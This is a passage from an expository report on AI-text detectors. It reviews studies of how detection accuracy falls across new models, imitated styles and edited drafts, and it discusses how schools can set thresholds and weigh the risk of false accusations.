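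Even within the cluster, a detector may transfer too poorly for a school to use. If the scores of human and machine essays follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.8 catches about 13% of machine essays at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with an AUC of 0.9 catches about 30%.

One possible reason for the divide is that newer models write less predictable prose, as Clark and colleagues found with n-gram measures. A detector trained on GPT-4 essays may have learned that low perplexity indicates machine-written text. It would then classify essays with higher perplexity as human.

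*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tests detection on text from 23 OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models released between June 2023 and August 2026. The models reduced each of 4,000 abstracts, published in the scientific journal *PNAS* before ChatGPT's release, to key points and wrote a new abstract from them. The main detector was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a neural model, but the researchers repeated the tests with a classical detector based on word frequencies.

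The classical detector estimates how often each word occurs in a human sentence and in a machine sentence. If a word occurs in 3% of machine sentences and 1% of human ones, its presence adds ln(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, to a sentence's score, and its absence adds ln(0.97/0.99), or −0.02. The detector sums these amounts over the vocabulary to score each sentence, then averages the sentence scores across the text.

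Nakajima and Mizuno set each threshold to flag 1% of other human abstracts from the same journal. They then compared detectors trained on the model under test with detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models:

| Detector | Trained on the model under test (median of 23 models) | GPT-5, trained only on earlier OpenAI models | Muse-Glimmer, trained only on earlier Meta models |
|---|---|---|---|
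| Classical, word frequencies | 92.9% caught | 4.4% caught | 1.8% caught |
| Neural, RoBERTa | 99.9% caught | 26.6% caught | 3.8% caught |

These failures occurred because the new models' texts scored in the range that the detector classifies as human. A shift in the scores of human texts cannot explain them, because the threshold came from the same kind of human abstracts as those in the test.

The collapses were rare, and for 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors, the neural detector trained only on earlier models still caught at least 85% of the new model's texts. The two exceptions, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, were also the two whose vocabulary differed most from their nearest predecessor's. The researchers measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two bodies of text have identical word frequencies and 1 when they share no words. Across all pairs of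 models, detectors tended to transfer worse when the divergence was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for the classical detector and −0.85 for the neural one.

Detectors also differ in which models' text they miss. Nakajima and Mizuno sent the same rewritten abstracts to Pangram, a commercial detector. It missed 6.5% of those rewritten by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, and flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

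A model's age does not reliably predict how hard its texts are to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that one of its neural detectors scored better on newer generators than on older ones, most likely because the detector's training data had few texts by the small, early models and many that resembled the output of current commercial ones.

### When retraining helps

Retraining works best when the genre stays the same and only the generator is new. Hao trained a detector on essays from all seven GPT models, and it recognised essays by each of them very well. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, a neural detector retrained on each new model and its predecessors caught a median of 99.3%.

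Comparing a new model's vocabulary with that of the models already in the training set can help a developer decide when to retest a detector. The comparison requires a few thousand texts by the new model and no human texts. A small divergence suggests that the old detector will probably still work, while a large one is a reason to retest it immediately.

Detectors need the old training texts as well as new ones, because students still use older models and essays written with them remain in circulation. Neural detectors trained on text from each of the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of the abstracts GPT-4 had rewritten.

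Using a separate detector for each language model can flag more human text by mistake. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 neural detectors, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. Each detector alone flagged about 1% of human abstracts, but together they flagged 11.9%. The total would have been 21% if their mistakes had been independent, so the detectors often flagged the same human abstracts. A single detector trained on text from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed 34% of the abstracts Muse-Glimmer wrote, even though its training set included some of that model's abstracts.

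Training on more generators can also make a classifier miss more machine texts. El Attar and colleagues trained their classical classifier on arguments from an online debate forum, with machine texts by all 30 models. They tested it on a separate collection from the same forum, in which GPT, Llama and Mistral models had written the replies from a different kind of prompt. It caught only 26% of the machine texts. When they limited the machine texts in both training and testing to OpenAI and Llama models, it caught 90%. Removing Mistral from the test may account for some of the improvement, so it is unclear how much came from dropping irrelevant training texts.

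A new genre is harder to handle because the developer needs human texts as well as machine ones. Shen and colleagues found that pooling more benchmarks did not restore a neural detector's in-domain performance. Adapting the detector with ten human and ten machine texts from the new genre raised the average share of machine texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 59% to 63%, and combining the adapted detector with the original raised it to 69%.

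Human writing changes over time too. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) trained detectors on abstracts from 2010 or earlier and tested them on abstracts up to 2020, all written before ChatGPT. The detectors wrongly flagged later abstracts more often than earlier ones. Texts from before ChatGPT are the safest human training data, but they therefore become less like current student writing every year.

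## Testing on different prompts, imitated styles and edited drafts

A model can write the same essay in very different ways, depending on the instruction. A bare request such as "Write an essay about technology in modern society" produces the model's default style, and many training corpora consist mostly of text written this way. A student can also ask for a persona, paste in earlier essays as samples, or ask the model to revise a draft. Each of these changes the features that a classical classifier measures.

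In the worked example of logistic regression, three features gave an essay a probability of 0.89 of being machine-generated. Suppose the student asks the same language model for a personal story instead, and the new version has a sentence-length spread of 9 words, with 15 nominalisations and 40 first-person pronouns per 1,000 words. The weighted features are then −0.54, −0.66 and −1.00. The sum s falls to −2.60 and the probability to 0.07, although the language model wrote both versions entirely.

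A developer needs separate tests for plain prompts, imitated styles and edited drafts. A detector makes an error if it misses an essay that a model wrote from a plain prompt or in an imitated style, because the model produced all the wording. An edited draft still contains some of the person's own wording, so whether flagging it is an error depends on what the school or publisher allows.

Prompts can be held out of training in the same way as genres and generators. Even when a classifier trains on text from every prompt, text from some prompts can be harder to classify. The neural classifiers in *Stylometry Analysis of Human and Machine Text for Academic Integrity* (2026) trained on machine texts from a normal prompt and a stricter one, and did significantly better on those from the normal prompt.

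### Plain prompts and sampling settings

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Zhengyang Shan and colleagues at Boston University tested a logistic regression classifier on both generated and edited text. Its 14 features cover vocabulary, word entropy, burstiness of word frequencies, sentence and text length, punctuation, grammatical depth, readability, and the shares of vowels and consonants. They collected 4,998 human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, arXiv, Reddit answers and Reddit stories, and generated 39,916 machine texts with eight open-weight models. They fitted the classifier to equal numbers of human and machine texts, tested it on a random fifth of the texts, and repeated this ten times.

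Accuracy averaged 91.7% with all genres and models combined. Classifiers fitted to one model at a time ranged from 99.1% accuracy on Qwen 7B to 79.5% on GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model. The 14 features carried less evidence about GPT-OSS 120B, and the low accuracy was not a failure to transfer, because the classifier had trained on that model's own texts. Restricting the texts to a single genre as well raised accuracy on GPT-OSS 120B to between 84% for arXiv abstracts and 96% for stories.

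The prompts were simple and varied by source. For Wikipedia, the model received a title and a minimum length. For Reddit answers, it was also given a voice, such as a confident expert or a ten-year-old who may make grammatical mistakes. The example prompt for arXiv asks the model to rephrase an article's abstract, which is closer to editing than to writing from scratch. Training and test texts came from the same kinds of prompt, so the 91.7% result does not show how well the classifier would handle a new kind.

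Shan and colleagues tested how much of this accuracy came from differences in length. Removing the two features that measure length directly lowered accuracy only to 91.0%. They also split the corpus into four groups by length and refitted the classifier within each. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%, and lexical diversity was the most important feature in every group. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the accuracy, although texts within a group could still differ in length.

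Sampling settings also affect wording. Temperature (T) rescales the probabilities a model uses to pick each token, by raising each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total. If three candidate words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, the most likely word's probability rises to 0.69 at a temperature of 0.7 and to 0.91 at 0.3.

Shan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same 1,000 prompts at three temperatures. Classifier accuracy was 82.2% at 0.3, 80.7% at 0.7 and 79.5% at 1.0, and lexical diversity was the most important feature each time. The decline is small, and some of it may be chance. They appear to have fitted a new classifier at each temperature, so the experiment did not test how a classifier trained at 0.7 would do on text produced at 1.0.

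In the main experiment, accuracy for the same model at the same temperature of 0.7 was 97.8%. The paper warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the temperature test used a smaller set of prompts. But a regression on 14 features should not need many thousands of texts, so a gap of 17 points suggests that the choice of texts mattered much more than the temperature. The gap also makes it hard to interpret the results for two commercial models, each tested on 2,500 texts. Accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. Those models may write more like people than most of the open ones, or the smaller experiments may have been harder for some other reason.

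### Imitating well-known authors

In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested how much imitation helps machine-generated text pass as human. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists with substantial work published before 2022. It gave five passages by one author to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. It then turned that subject into a plain prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and gave it to the same model. The imitation prompts and the plain prompts each produced 297 passages, three for every author.

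Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that detectors could not rely on formatting. GPT-5.5 often wrote about 1.5 times the requested length, and cutting its passages left them ending mid-thought. Epoch AI also removed the last sentence of the other passages so that detectors could not identify GPT-5.5 by its abrupt endings.

It submitted everything to three commercial detectors at their default settings, none of which is a classical classifier of the kind described here. According to Epoch AI, Pangram is a neural classifier, GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across the text, and Originality.ai is a classifier trained on a large labelled corpus.

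| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain prompt, missed | Imitation, missed | Imitation in scientific writing, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

The detectors caught almost all the machine passages written from a plain prompt. They missed between a tenth and a fifth of the passages written to imitate a style, and a larger share in science. Imitated fiction was the easiest genre to catch, with miss rates of 1% to 5%, but 16 of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged were fiction.

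Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted these verdicts as misses because a model had written the whole passage. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

The true false-positive rate could also be above zero, even though none of the 495 human passages was flagged. If the passages were independent, a detector with a true rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Five passages by one author are not independent, so the true rate could be somewhat higher still. The passages also came from established writers, not students following an essay template.

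The results suggest that imitation would be a serious problem for a classical classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, the logistic regression by Shan and colleagues caught only 80% of machine texts, even though the prompts were familiar and none of the texts were imitations. The corpora differ, so this figure is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. A classical classifier's detection rate would probably fall at least as much as the commercial detectors' did, unless its training set also contained imitations. This is an inference, because nobody has run classical classifiers on Epoch AI's passages.

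### Imitating ordinary writers

A model's training data may include a well-known blogger's work, but a student's essays are usually private. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could imitate 400 people who had written emails, blogs, forum posts or news articles. Each model received a summary of a real text and five other samples by the same author, and had to write the text in that author's style. As a baseline, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone.

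GPTZero judged 99% to 100% of the original texts to be human. For two of the models, it gave the same verdict on these shares of the machine versions:

| Genre | GPT-4o, no samples | GPT-4o, five samples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no samples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 0.1% | 16.9% | 1.9% | 54.3% |
| Forum posts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
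| Blogs | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 18.7% |

Samples helped Gemini in every genre but helped GPT-4o only with emails. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero was tuned to recognise GPT models. If so, the difference would not show that Gemini imitates better.

Changing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference, but the choice of samples mattered. With samples close in length to the target text, the share of forum posts that GPTZero classified as human rose from 11% to 52%, averaged over three models, while the share of emails fell from 37% to 24%. A detector's miss rate on imitations therefore applies to the imitation method tested, and a small change in the prompt can multiply or reduce it.

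A text can pass as human without passing as the work of a particular person. A separate model, trained to judge whether two texts share an author, matched about 96% of the imitated emails to the person being imitated, but only 17% to 21% of the imitated blog posts. Emails and news follow conventions that leave little room for a personal style, so a language model can imitate individual writers more easily in those genres.

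In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, by Gupta and Ishihara, newer models also had trouble imitating Amazon reviewers. The study used the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style out of 2,144. Each of six models saw three reviews by one person, then reviewed a different kind of product in that person's style. A neural model of authorial style placed 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations as close to the originals as texts by one author usually are. The rate was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and zero for the other three.

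Most of Gemini's success came from copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to sentences in the samples, while 58 sentences recurred between the two halves of the reviewers' own texts. An instruction not to copy reduced Gemini's total only to 690. Copying may also help explain why Pangram missed 48% of the scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro in Epoch AI's test, but Epoch AI did not check for it. Five of the six models imitated the more consistent reviewers significantly better, so a typical person would probably be harder to imitate than these 100.

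Gupta and Ishihara also trained a classical classifier, a random forest, on the imitations. It used the frequencies of words and word pairs to identify each review's author as a human or one of the six models. It was right 87% of the time for reviewers absent from its training data. It recognised more than 95% of the human reviews but fewer than 74% of Gemini's, and it most often mistook the rest of Gemini's for human reviews.

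So a classical classifier can recognise imitations when its training set includes them, but part of this success may come from typing conventions. Six contractions, such as "I've" and "don't", each appear twice among the forest's 20 most important features, taking up 12 of the 20 places. Most likely, one version has a straight apostrophe and the other a curly one. Word processors often change one into the other automatically, so a student's essay could gain or lose that evidence without any change of wording. Converting all apostrophes to one form and refitting the forest would show how much of the 87% depends on apostrophe style.

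Paraphrasing services and so-called humanizers also move machine text away from a model's default style, and some detectors identify the altered text better than others.

### Human drafts that a model has edited

Shan and colleagues had three models revise 1,000 human documents, 200 from each of five genres. Each model revised every document using 31 instructions, such as "Paraphrase this", with target amounts of change of 30%, 50% and 70%, which produced 279,000 edited texts. They set aside the edited versions of 20 documents for training and testing classifiers and analysed the other 273,420 texts.

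They measured how much each text was actually edited by the edit ratio, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer version. Changing "She would hold the phone an inch from her ear" to "She held the phone an inch from her ear" takes one deletion and one substitution. The longer version has ten words, so the ratio is 0.2. In 88% of the edited texts, the ratio was 0.4 or higher. Only one of the 31 instructions limited the editing to correcting spelling, grammar and punctuation, so the results mainly describe heavy rewriting.

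They compared their logistic regression with EditLens, a neural model that estimates how much a language model has edited a text:

| Texts to separate | Logistic regression: AUC | Logistic regression: caught at 1% false positives | EditLens: AUC | EditLens: caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generated | 0.97 | 80.1% | 1.00 | 98.7% |
| Edited and generated | 0.98 | 78.5% | 0.85 | 6.9% |
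| Human and edited | 0.80 | 17.5% | 0.97 | 76.0% |

The logistic regression could tell edited text from generated text but often confused it with unedited human text. EditLens had more trouble telling edited text from generated text. Averaging the two scores gave an AUC of 0.99 for edited against generated text and 0.94 for human against edited text.

At the threshold that gave the best macro F1 for separating human from edited text, the logistic regression detected about 87% of the 273,420 edited texts. Its accuracy on equal numbers of human and edited texts was only 72.5%, which implies that it also wrongly flagged roughly 40% of the human texts.

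A classifier trained only on human and fully generated texts seldom flags edited drafts. When Shan and colleagues applied theirs to the edited corpus, it flagged 8.5% of texts with an edit ratio of up to 0.2, probably not much more than its rate on unedited human texts. It flagged 32.4% of those with a ratio between 0.6 and 0.8. A school using such a classifier would miss most students who had a model rewrite their draft, and would rarely accuse those who only had their grammar corrected.

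Shan and colleagues attribute the weak separation to the direction in which editing moves the features. Generated texts had higher lexical diversity and entropy than human ones. Editing raised lexical diversity only slightly, by 0.24 standard deviations of the paired differences, and lowered entropy by 0.28.

The fall in entropy may be largely an effect of length. Instructions to be concise shortened the texts most and lowered entropy most, while instructions to add detail lengthened the texts and raised entropy. The checks on length covered the generated texts but not the edited ones. Length may also help to separate edited from generated text, because an edited document partly keeps its source's length, while several generation prompts asked for only 200 to 300 words.

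The paper's claim that editing sharply lowers the share of content words is doubtful. Its main text reports a fall of 3.1 standard deviations and calls this the strongest sign of editing. But the appendix breaks the same measure down by type of edit and shows a rise for seven of the eight types and almost no change for the eighth. Those figures cannot combine into a large fall. *Voice Under Revision* found that function words became 8% less common when models revised personal stories, which also points to a rise in content words. Until someone resolves the contradiction, this feature is not a reliable basis for an editing detector.

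The 14 features also leave out evidence that a classical classifier could use. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" was 21 times as common. A classifier that also used word frequencies might therefore score above 0.80 at separating edited from human text.

### How much the editing instruction matters

In *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revise 300 personal stories three times: once to improve them, once to rewrite them, and once to improve them while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. He compared 13 measures of style, such as vocabulary, punctuation and the rate of contractions, before and after revision.

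When asked to improve the stories, all three models moved each of the 13 measures in the same direction. Lexical diversity, measured by MTLD, rose by 53%, the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%, and contractions became 31% less common. The average change across the measures was 1.11 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 when the models were asked to rewrite and 0.76 when they were asked to preserve the author's voice. Asking them to keep the voice therefore reduced the change by about a third, but lexical diversity still rose by 35%.

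The size of these changes suggests that a classical classifier could detect this kind of editing. Honoré's R, a measure of vocabulary richness, rose by an average of 1.74 standard deviations when the prompt asked for improvement. If its values follow bell curves of equal width before and after editing, that measure alone would give an AUC of about 0.89, higher than the 0.80 that Shan and colleagues got with 14 features.

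The starting text probably explains part of the difference. Van Nuenen's stories were informal, far from a model's polished default style. Contractions fell most in transcripts of spoken stories and least in recollections written for a study. Encyclopedia articles and abstracts are already formal, so editing has less to change. The editing model matters too. When the models were asked to improve a text, the average change was 0.60 standard deviations for GPT-5.4 and 1.45 for Gemini.

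Editing by a language model also makes it harder to match a text to its writer's known work. Van Nuenen tried to match each revised story to its original by finding the closest in style among all 300 originals. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's revisions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. A teacher who compares an edited essay with a student's earlier work may therefore find a poor match even though the student wrote the draft.

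### Polished, rewritten and summarised text

Few researchers have tested classical classifiers on several kinds of model involvement at once. Schäfer and Steinebach (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of AI-Generated Text via Stylistic and Statistical Feature Modeling*, trained five classifiers on 220 features. They used texts by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Qwen from CUDRT, a dataset that separates fully generated text from text that models polished, rewrote or summarised. Their headline result, an F1 above 90%, applies only to the fully generated text. They also found greater lexical variety in human texts, while Shan and colleagues found the reverse.

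*Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (2025) reports on classifying ten-sentence texts with decision trees and boosted trees. The human texts were summaries of terms based on Wikipedia, and the machine texts included fully generated ones and the output of summarising and rephrasing programs. The best result was a Matthews correlation of 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trees were trained on all these kinds of text, so the score does not measure how well they would handle a new kind of edit.

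Other kinds of detector often flag human text after a model has made very small edits. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tested 12 neural, likelihood-based and commercial detectors on 300 human texts that five models had polished to different degrees. GLTR, a likelihood-based detector, flagged 7% of the untouched texts but 41% of those GPT-4o had polished with "extremely minor" changes. After similar polishing by the older Llama 2 7B, GPTZero flagged 65%, Pangram 43% and ZeroGPT 32%. The tests used versions from early 2025, and both Pangram and GPTZero have changed since.

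More polishing often made little difference to how many texts a detector flagged. RoBERTa-large, a neural detector, flagged 48% of texts after minor polishing and 52% after major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 10% whether the instruction was to change 1% or 75% of the words.

The labels describe what Saha and Feizi requested, but a model may change more than that. They discarded polished texts whose meaning differed too much from the original, which removed 38% of Llama 2's outputs in the tests with verbal labels such as "minor". In one example of "extremely minor" polishing, GPT-4o corrected capitals and commas but also put asterisks around film titles, and that formatting alone could affect a detector's result.

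Saha and Feizi recommend also training detectors on polished text. *SnapJudge* (2026), which concerns scientific writing, does this because its two-label neural detectors could not separate polished text from generated text. Its three-label training set has 114,095 human passages, 113,568 generated ones and 71,031 polished ones. All the polished passages came from a single instruction to improve fluency and clarity, so other kinds of editing would need to be tested separately.

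Shan and colleagues also trained their 14-feature classifier to label texts as human, edited or generated, and it was right 75% of the time. It labelled 32% of the edited texts human and 19% of the human texts edited, so it could not reliably distinguish texts a model had edited from those it had not. It correctly labelled 89% of the generated texts, and mislabelled 5.5% of the edited texts and 6.4% of the human ones as generated.

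## Setting the threshold and acting on a flagged text

Software usually sets a classifier's threshold at a probability of 0.5, which gives a false accusation the same weight as a missed machine-written essay. Most schools would consider a false accusation worse, so they need to set their own threshold.

### Reading the threshold off human essays

The school can set the threshold without any machine-generated texts. It chooses the false-positive rate it can tolerate, say 1%, then scores human essays that the classifier did not train on, of the same genre and length as the essays it will check. With 1,000 such essays, it puts the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so that ten essays, or 1%, score above it. It can then use machine-generated texts to measure what share of them the threshold catches.

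A small sample makes the threshold unreliable. If a school uses 1,000 human-written essays to set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the true rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. With 100 essays, only one may fall above the threshold, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%.

The threshold has to be set on texts of the same genre as the text being checked, because in the MAGE tests a threshold learned on other genres wrongly flagged roughly a third of the human texts in a new genre.

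### Minimum length and an undecided band

Suppose a detector's scores on 400-word human essays have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of the essays. If the score is an average over the words of a text, scores on 100-word human answers have a standard deviation of about 2, because each is averaged over a quarter as many words. The same threshold is then only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and flags 12% of the answers.

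A school can set a separate threshold for each text length or refuse to score anything below a minimum length. Hao and Fauss (2024), in *Test Security in Remote Testing Age*, show one way to find that minimum. They cut 200 human and 200 ChatGPT essays to their first 10 words, then 20, and so on up to 400, and measured the perplexity of each piece under GPT-2. Below about 100 words, perplexity generally could not separate the two groups. A classical classifier that relies on function-word rates probably needs more text than that.

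Two essays that score just above and just below the threshold provide nearly the same evidence, but the school will contact only one of the students. A second, lower threshold creates a band in which the detector gives no verdict. Suppose human and machine scores follow bell curves of equal width, with means three standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of human essays then catches 75% of machine ones. If 5% of human essays score above the lower threshold, the band contains 4% of human essays and 16% of machine ones. Among 9,000 human and 1,000 machine essays, that is 360 human and 160 machine essays. Most students in the band would have written their own work, so a school should treat a score there as no result rather than as mild suspicion.

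Commercial detectors have intermediate labels too, but these can mean different things. Version 2 of Pangram, a neural detector, could label a text "Possibly AI", "Likely AI" or "Mixed". *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) merged these three labels into one category, although "Possibly AI" indicates an uncertain result and "Mixed", as in Epoch AI's test, means part human and part machine.

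Turnitin's percentage estimates how much of a document a model wrote. The company does not report figures below 20%. Lucky Atamhenwan tested the detector on 81 essays, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). It flagged none of the fully human essays. Its score was often too high for essays in which a model had written 15–40% of the words, and consistently too low for those in which a model had written 70–100%.

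### How many flags are wrong

A teacher cannot work out from the false-positive rate alone what share of flagged essays are human-written, because that share also depends on how many students used a model. Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays and the detector catches 90% of the machine-generated ones.

| Share machine-generated | False-positive rate | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
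|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 10% | 6% | 900 | 540 | 37.5% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. When 10% of essays are machine-generated, the odds that an unexamined essay is machine-generated are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90 here, so they become 10 to 1. At a 6% false-positive rate the multiplier is only 15, and the odds become 5 to 3.

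A classifier's output probability needs the same correction. The logistic regression in the earlier worked example gave an essay a 0.89 probability of being machine-generated. If its developer trained it on equal numbers of human and machine texts, that figure applies only where half of all essays are machine-generated. In a school where the share is 10%, the probability falls to about 0.48.

The middle row of the table is plausible for classical classifiers. The support vector machines that Zu and colleagues trained on English-test essays wrongly flagged 1.4% to 4.1% of human essays, even on familiar questions. If 10% of essays were machine-generated and the detector caught 90% of them, between 12% and 29% of flags would be wrong. False flags are also more common for people who write formulaically. If a detector flags 20% of the essays such students wrote themselves, then under the same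 assumptions two out of three flags in that group are wrong.

Even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong flags when a detector checks many texts. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), a web article that draws on a memo from Washington State University, reports that the university's detector checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. At a 1% false-positive rate, the university estimated almost 1,500 wrong flags. That figure assumes that students wrote nearly all the assignments. If models had written a tenth of them, the estimate would be about 1,350.

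### Policy caps

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares detectors at an error rate that an institution is willing to tolerate. The institution sets a policy cap, the highest share of human texts it is willing to see flagged. Each detector then gets a threshold that meets the cap on the same texts, and the detectors are compared by the share of machine texts they miss. Comparing them at the same raw score would mean little, because each company scales its scores differently.

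They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles and 192 résumés. The rest were blogs and reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a set of passages on the same topics and of similar length. None of the four detectors was a classical classifier.

| Detector | Machine texts missed at a 0.5% cap | Machine texts missed at a 1% cap |
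|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source, trained on GPT-2 text) | over 99% | over 99% |

The ranges cover the four generators. Pangram's errors were close to zero, even at the stricter cap. GPTZero's 100% miss rate comes from how the product assigns scores. It wrongly flagged about 0.7% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so roughly 14 human passages must have had scores near the maximum. Bringing that rate under 0.5% required a threshold so high that the detector flagged nothing. A school that could accept 0.7% would find GPTZero nearly as good as Pangram on these texts.

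These results are less directly useful to a school than they look. The corpus contains no student essays. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same texts they used to count the errors, so a detector will probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The caps apply to the pooled corpus, half of which is novels. If a detector flags no novels, a 1% cap lets it flag 2% of everything else. The strictest cap, 0.01%, is too fine for the data, because one passage out of 1,992 is 0.05%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 human texts, even if it flagged none of them.

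Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false positives in education, partly because it should leave students free to use a model for grammar correction, but they had no lightly edited human texts to test this on. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested lightly edited abstracts and found that Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. A cap limits flags only on untouched human writing, so it does not protect a student who used a model to tidy up a draft.

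They expect detector performance to change as models and methods of disguising their text improve, and they call for regular published audits, like the stress tests regulators run on banks.

### Can anyone check a single score?

Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, argue that schools should not use detectors at all, however good the test results. Their main reason is that a detector's verdict on an essay cannot be verified. A doctor can follow a positive screening test with another kind of test, and the recipient of an email can see whether it was spam, but Bassett and colleagues say no outside evidence can settle who wrote a flagged essay, so error rates from laboratory tests cannot be checked against real cases. Many universities decide misconduct on the balance of probabilities, meaning guilt must be more likely than not. The paper holds that a detector's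 score cannot meet this standard, even in combination with stylistic markers, changes from earlier work or missing drafts.

They argue in part that a person could have written any text a model produces. That is true, and it rules out certainty, but the balance of probabilities requires only deciding which origin is more likely. In the first row of the table above, ten out of eleven flagged essays are machine-generated.

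They reply that this figure depends on the share of machine-generated essays, which nobody knows. In their example, with the same error rates, a flag is right 97.5% of the time if models wrote 300 of 1,000 papers, but 47.6% of the time if models wrote 10.

A school can get around much of this difficulty because it knows how many essays the detector flagged. Out of 10,000 essays, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate should wrongly flag no more than about 100, whatever the mix of human and machine essays. If it flagged 990, at most about 10% of the flags are wrong. If it flagged 278, the limit is 36%, and if it flagged only 120, the limit is 83% and a flag is very weak evidence. The school can calculate this without knowing what share of the essays are machine-written or what share of those the detector catches.

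It does need a false-positive rate that holds for the school's own students, and the critics have a stronger case here. Turnitin tested its detector on 700,000 papers from before 2019. Bassett and colleagues doubt that today's students write like those of 2018, since today's students read machine prose every day and may pick up its habits. A school could check by scoring essays that students write under supervision. If the detector flags none of 300, its false-positive rate on such essays is probably below 1%. But students write supervised essays in a hurry, and a carefully proofread essay from home may look more like a model's work, so this test could still understate the rate.

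The bound also describes flagged essays as a group. If a school punishes all 990 students, it punishes up to 100 who did nothing wrong, and it cannot identify them from the scores. Even a very high score can be wrong. When the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her 2019 book, a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026).

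Hao argues that institutions should agree on shared rules for using detectors, just as governments regulate cars despite accidents instead of banning them. The comparison works if a flag only starts an inquiry, which can correct the detector's errors, but not if the flag decides the outcome. Bassett and colleagues cite Geneva College, which in 2025 told staff to investigate any paper with a Turnitin score of 25% or more, and Brewton-Parker Christian University, which made students responsible for proving that their work was original.

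### What the features can tell a reviewer

With a classical classifier, a reviewer can ask whether the assignment explains a high score. In the worked example, nominalisations contributed most to the essay's "machine" score. An essay on industrialisation needs words like "production" and "urbanisation", and if the whole class used them at this rate, the feature is weak evidence about this student. Without its contribution, the probability would be 0.69, which may be under the threshold. A reviewer might also find that the classifier processed the file wrongly, for instance by treating lost paragraph breaks as a sign of machine origin.

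An explanation can therefore weaken a flag but not strengthen it, because the score already includes the nominalisations and citing them again counts the same evidence twice. Bassett and colleagues describe how this happens. A teacher sees a flag, looks for em dashes or phrases such as "in conclusion", and takes them as confirmation, although they are common in academic prose. The teacher also tends to overlook evidence against the flag, such as a personal example or a reference to something said in class.

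Knowing the features can also change how people write. A client told the ghostwriter Sally McGraw that several detectors had flagged her work. McGraw told NPR that she now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose.

### Other evidence of authorship

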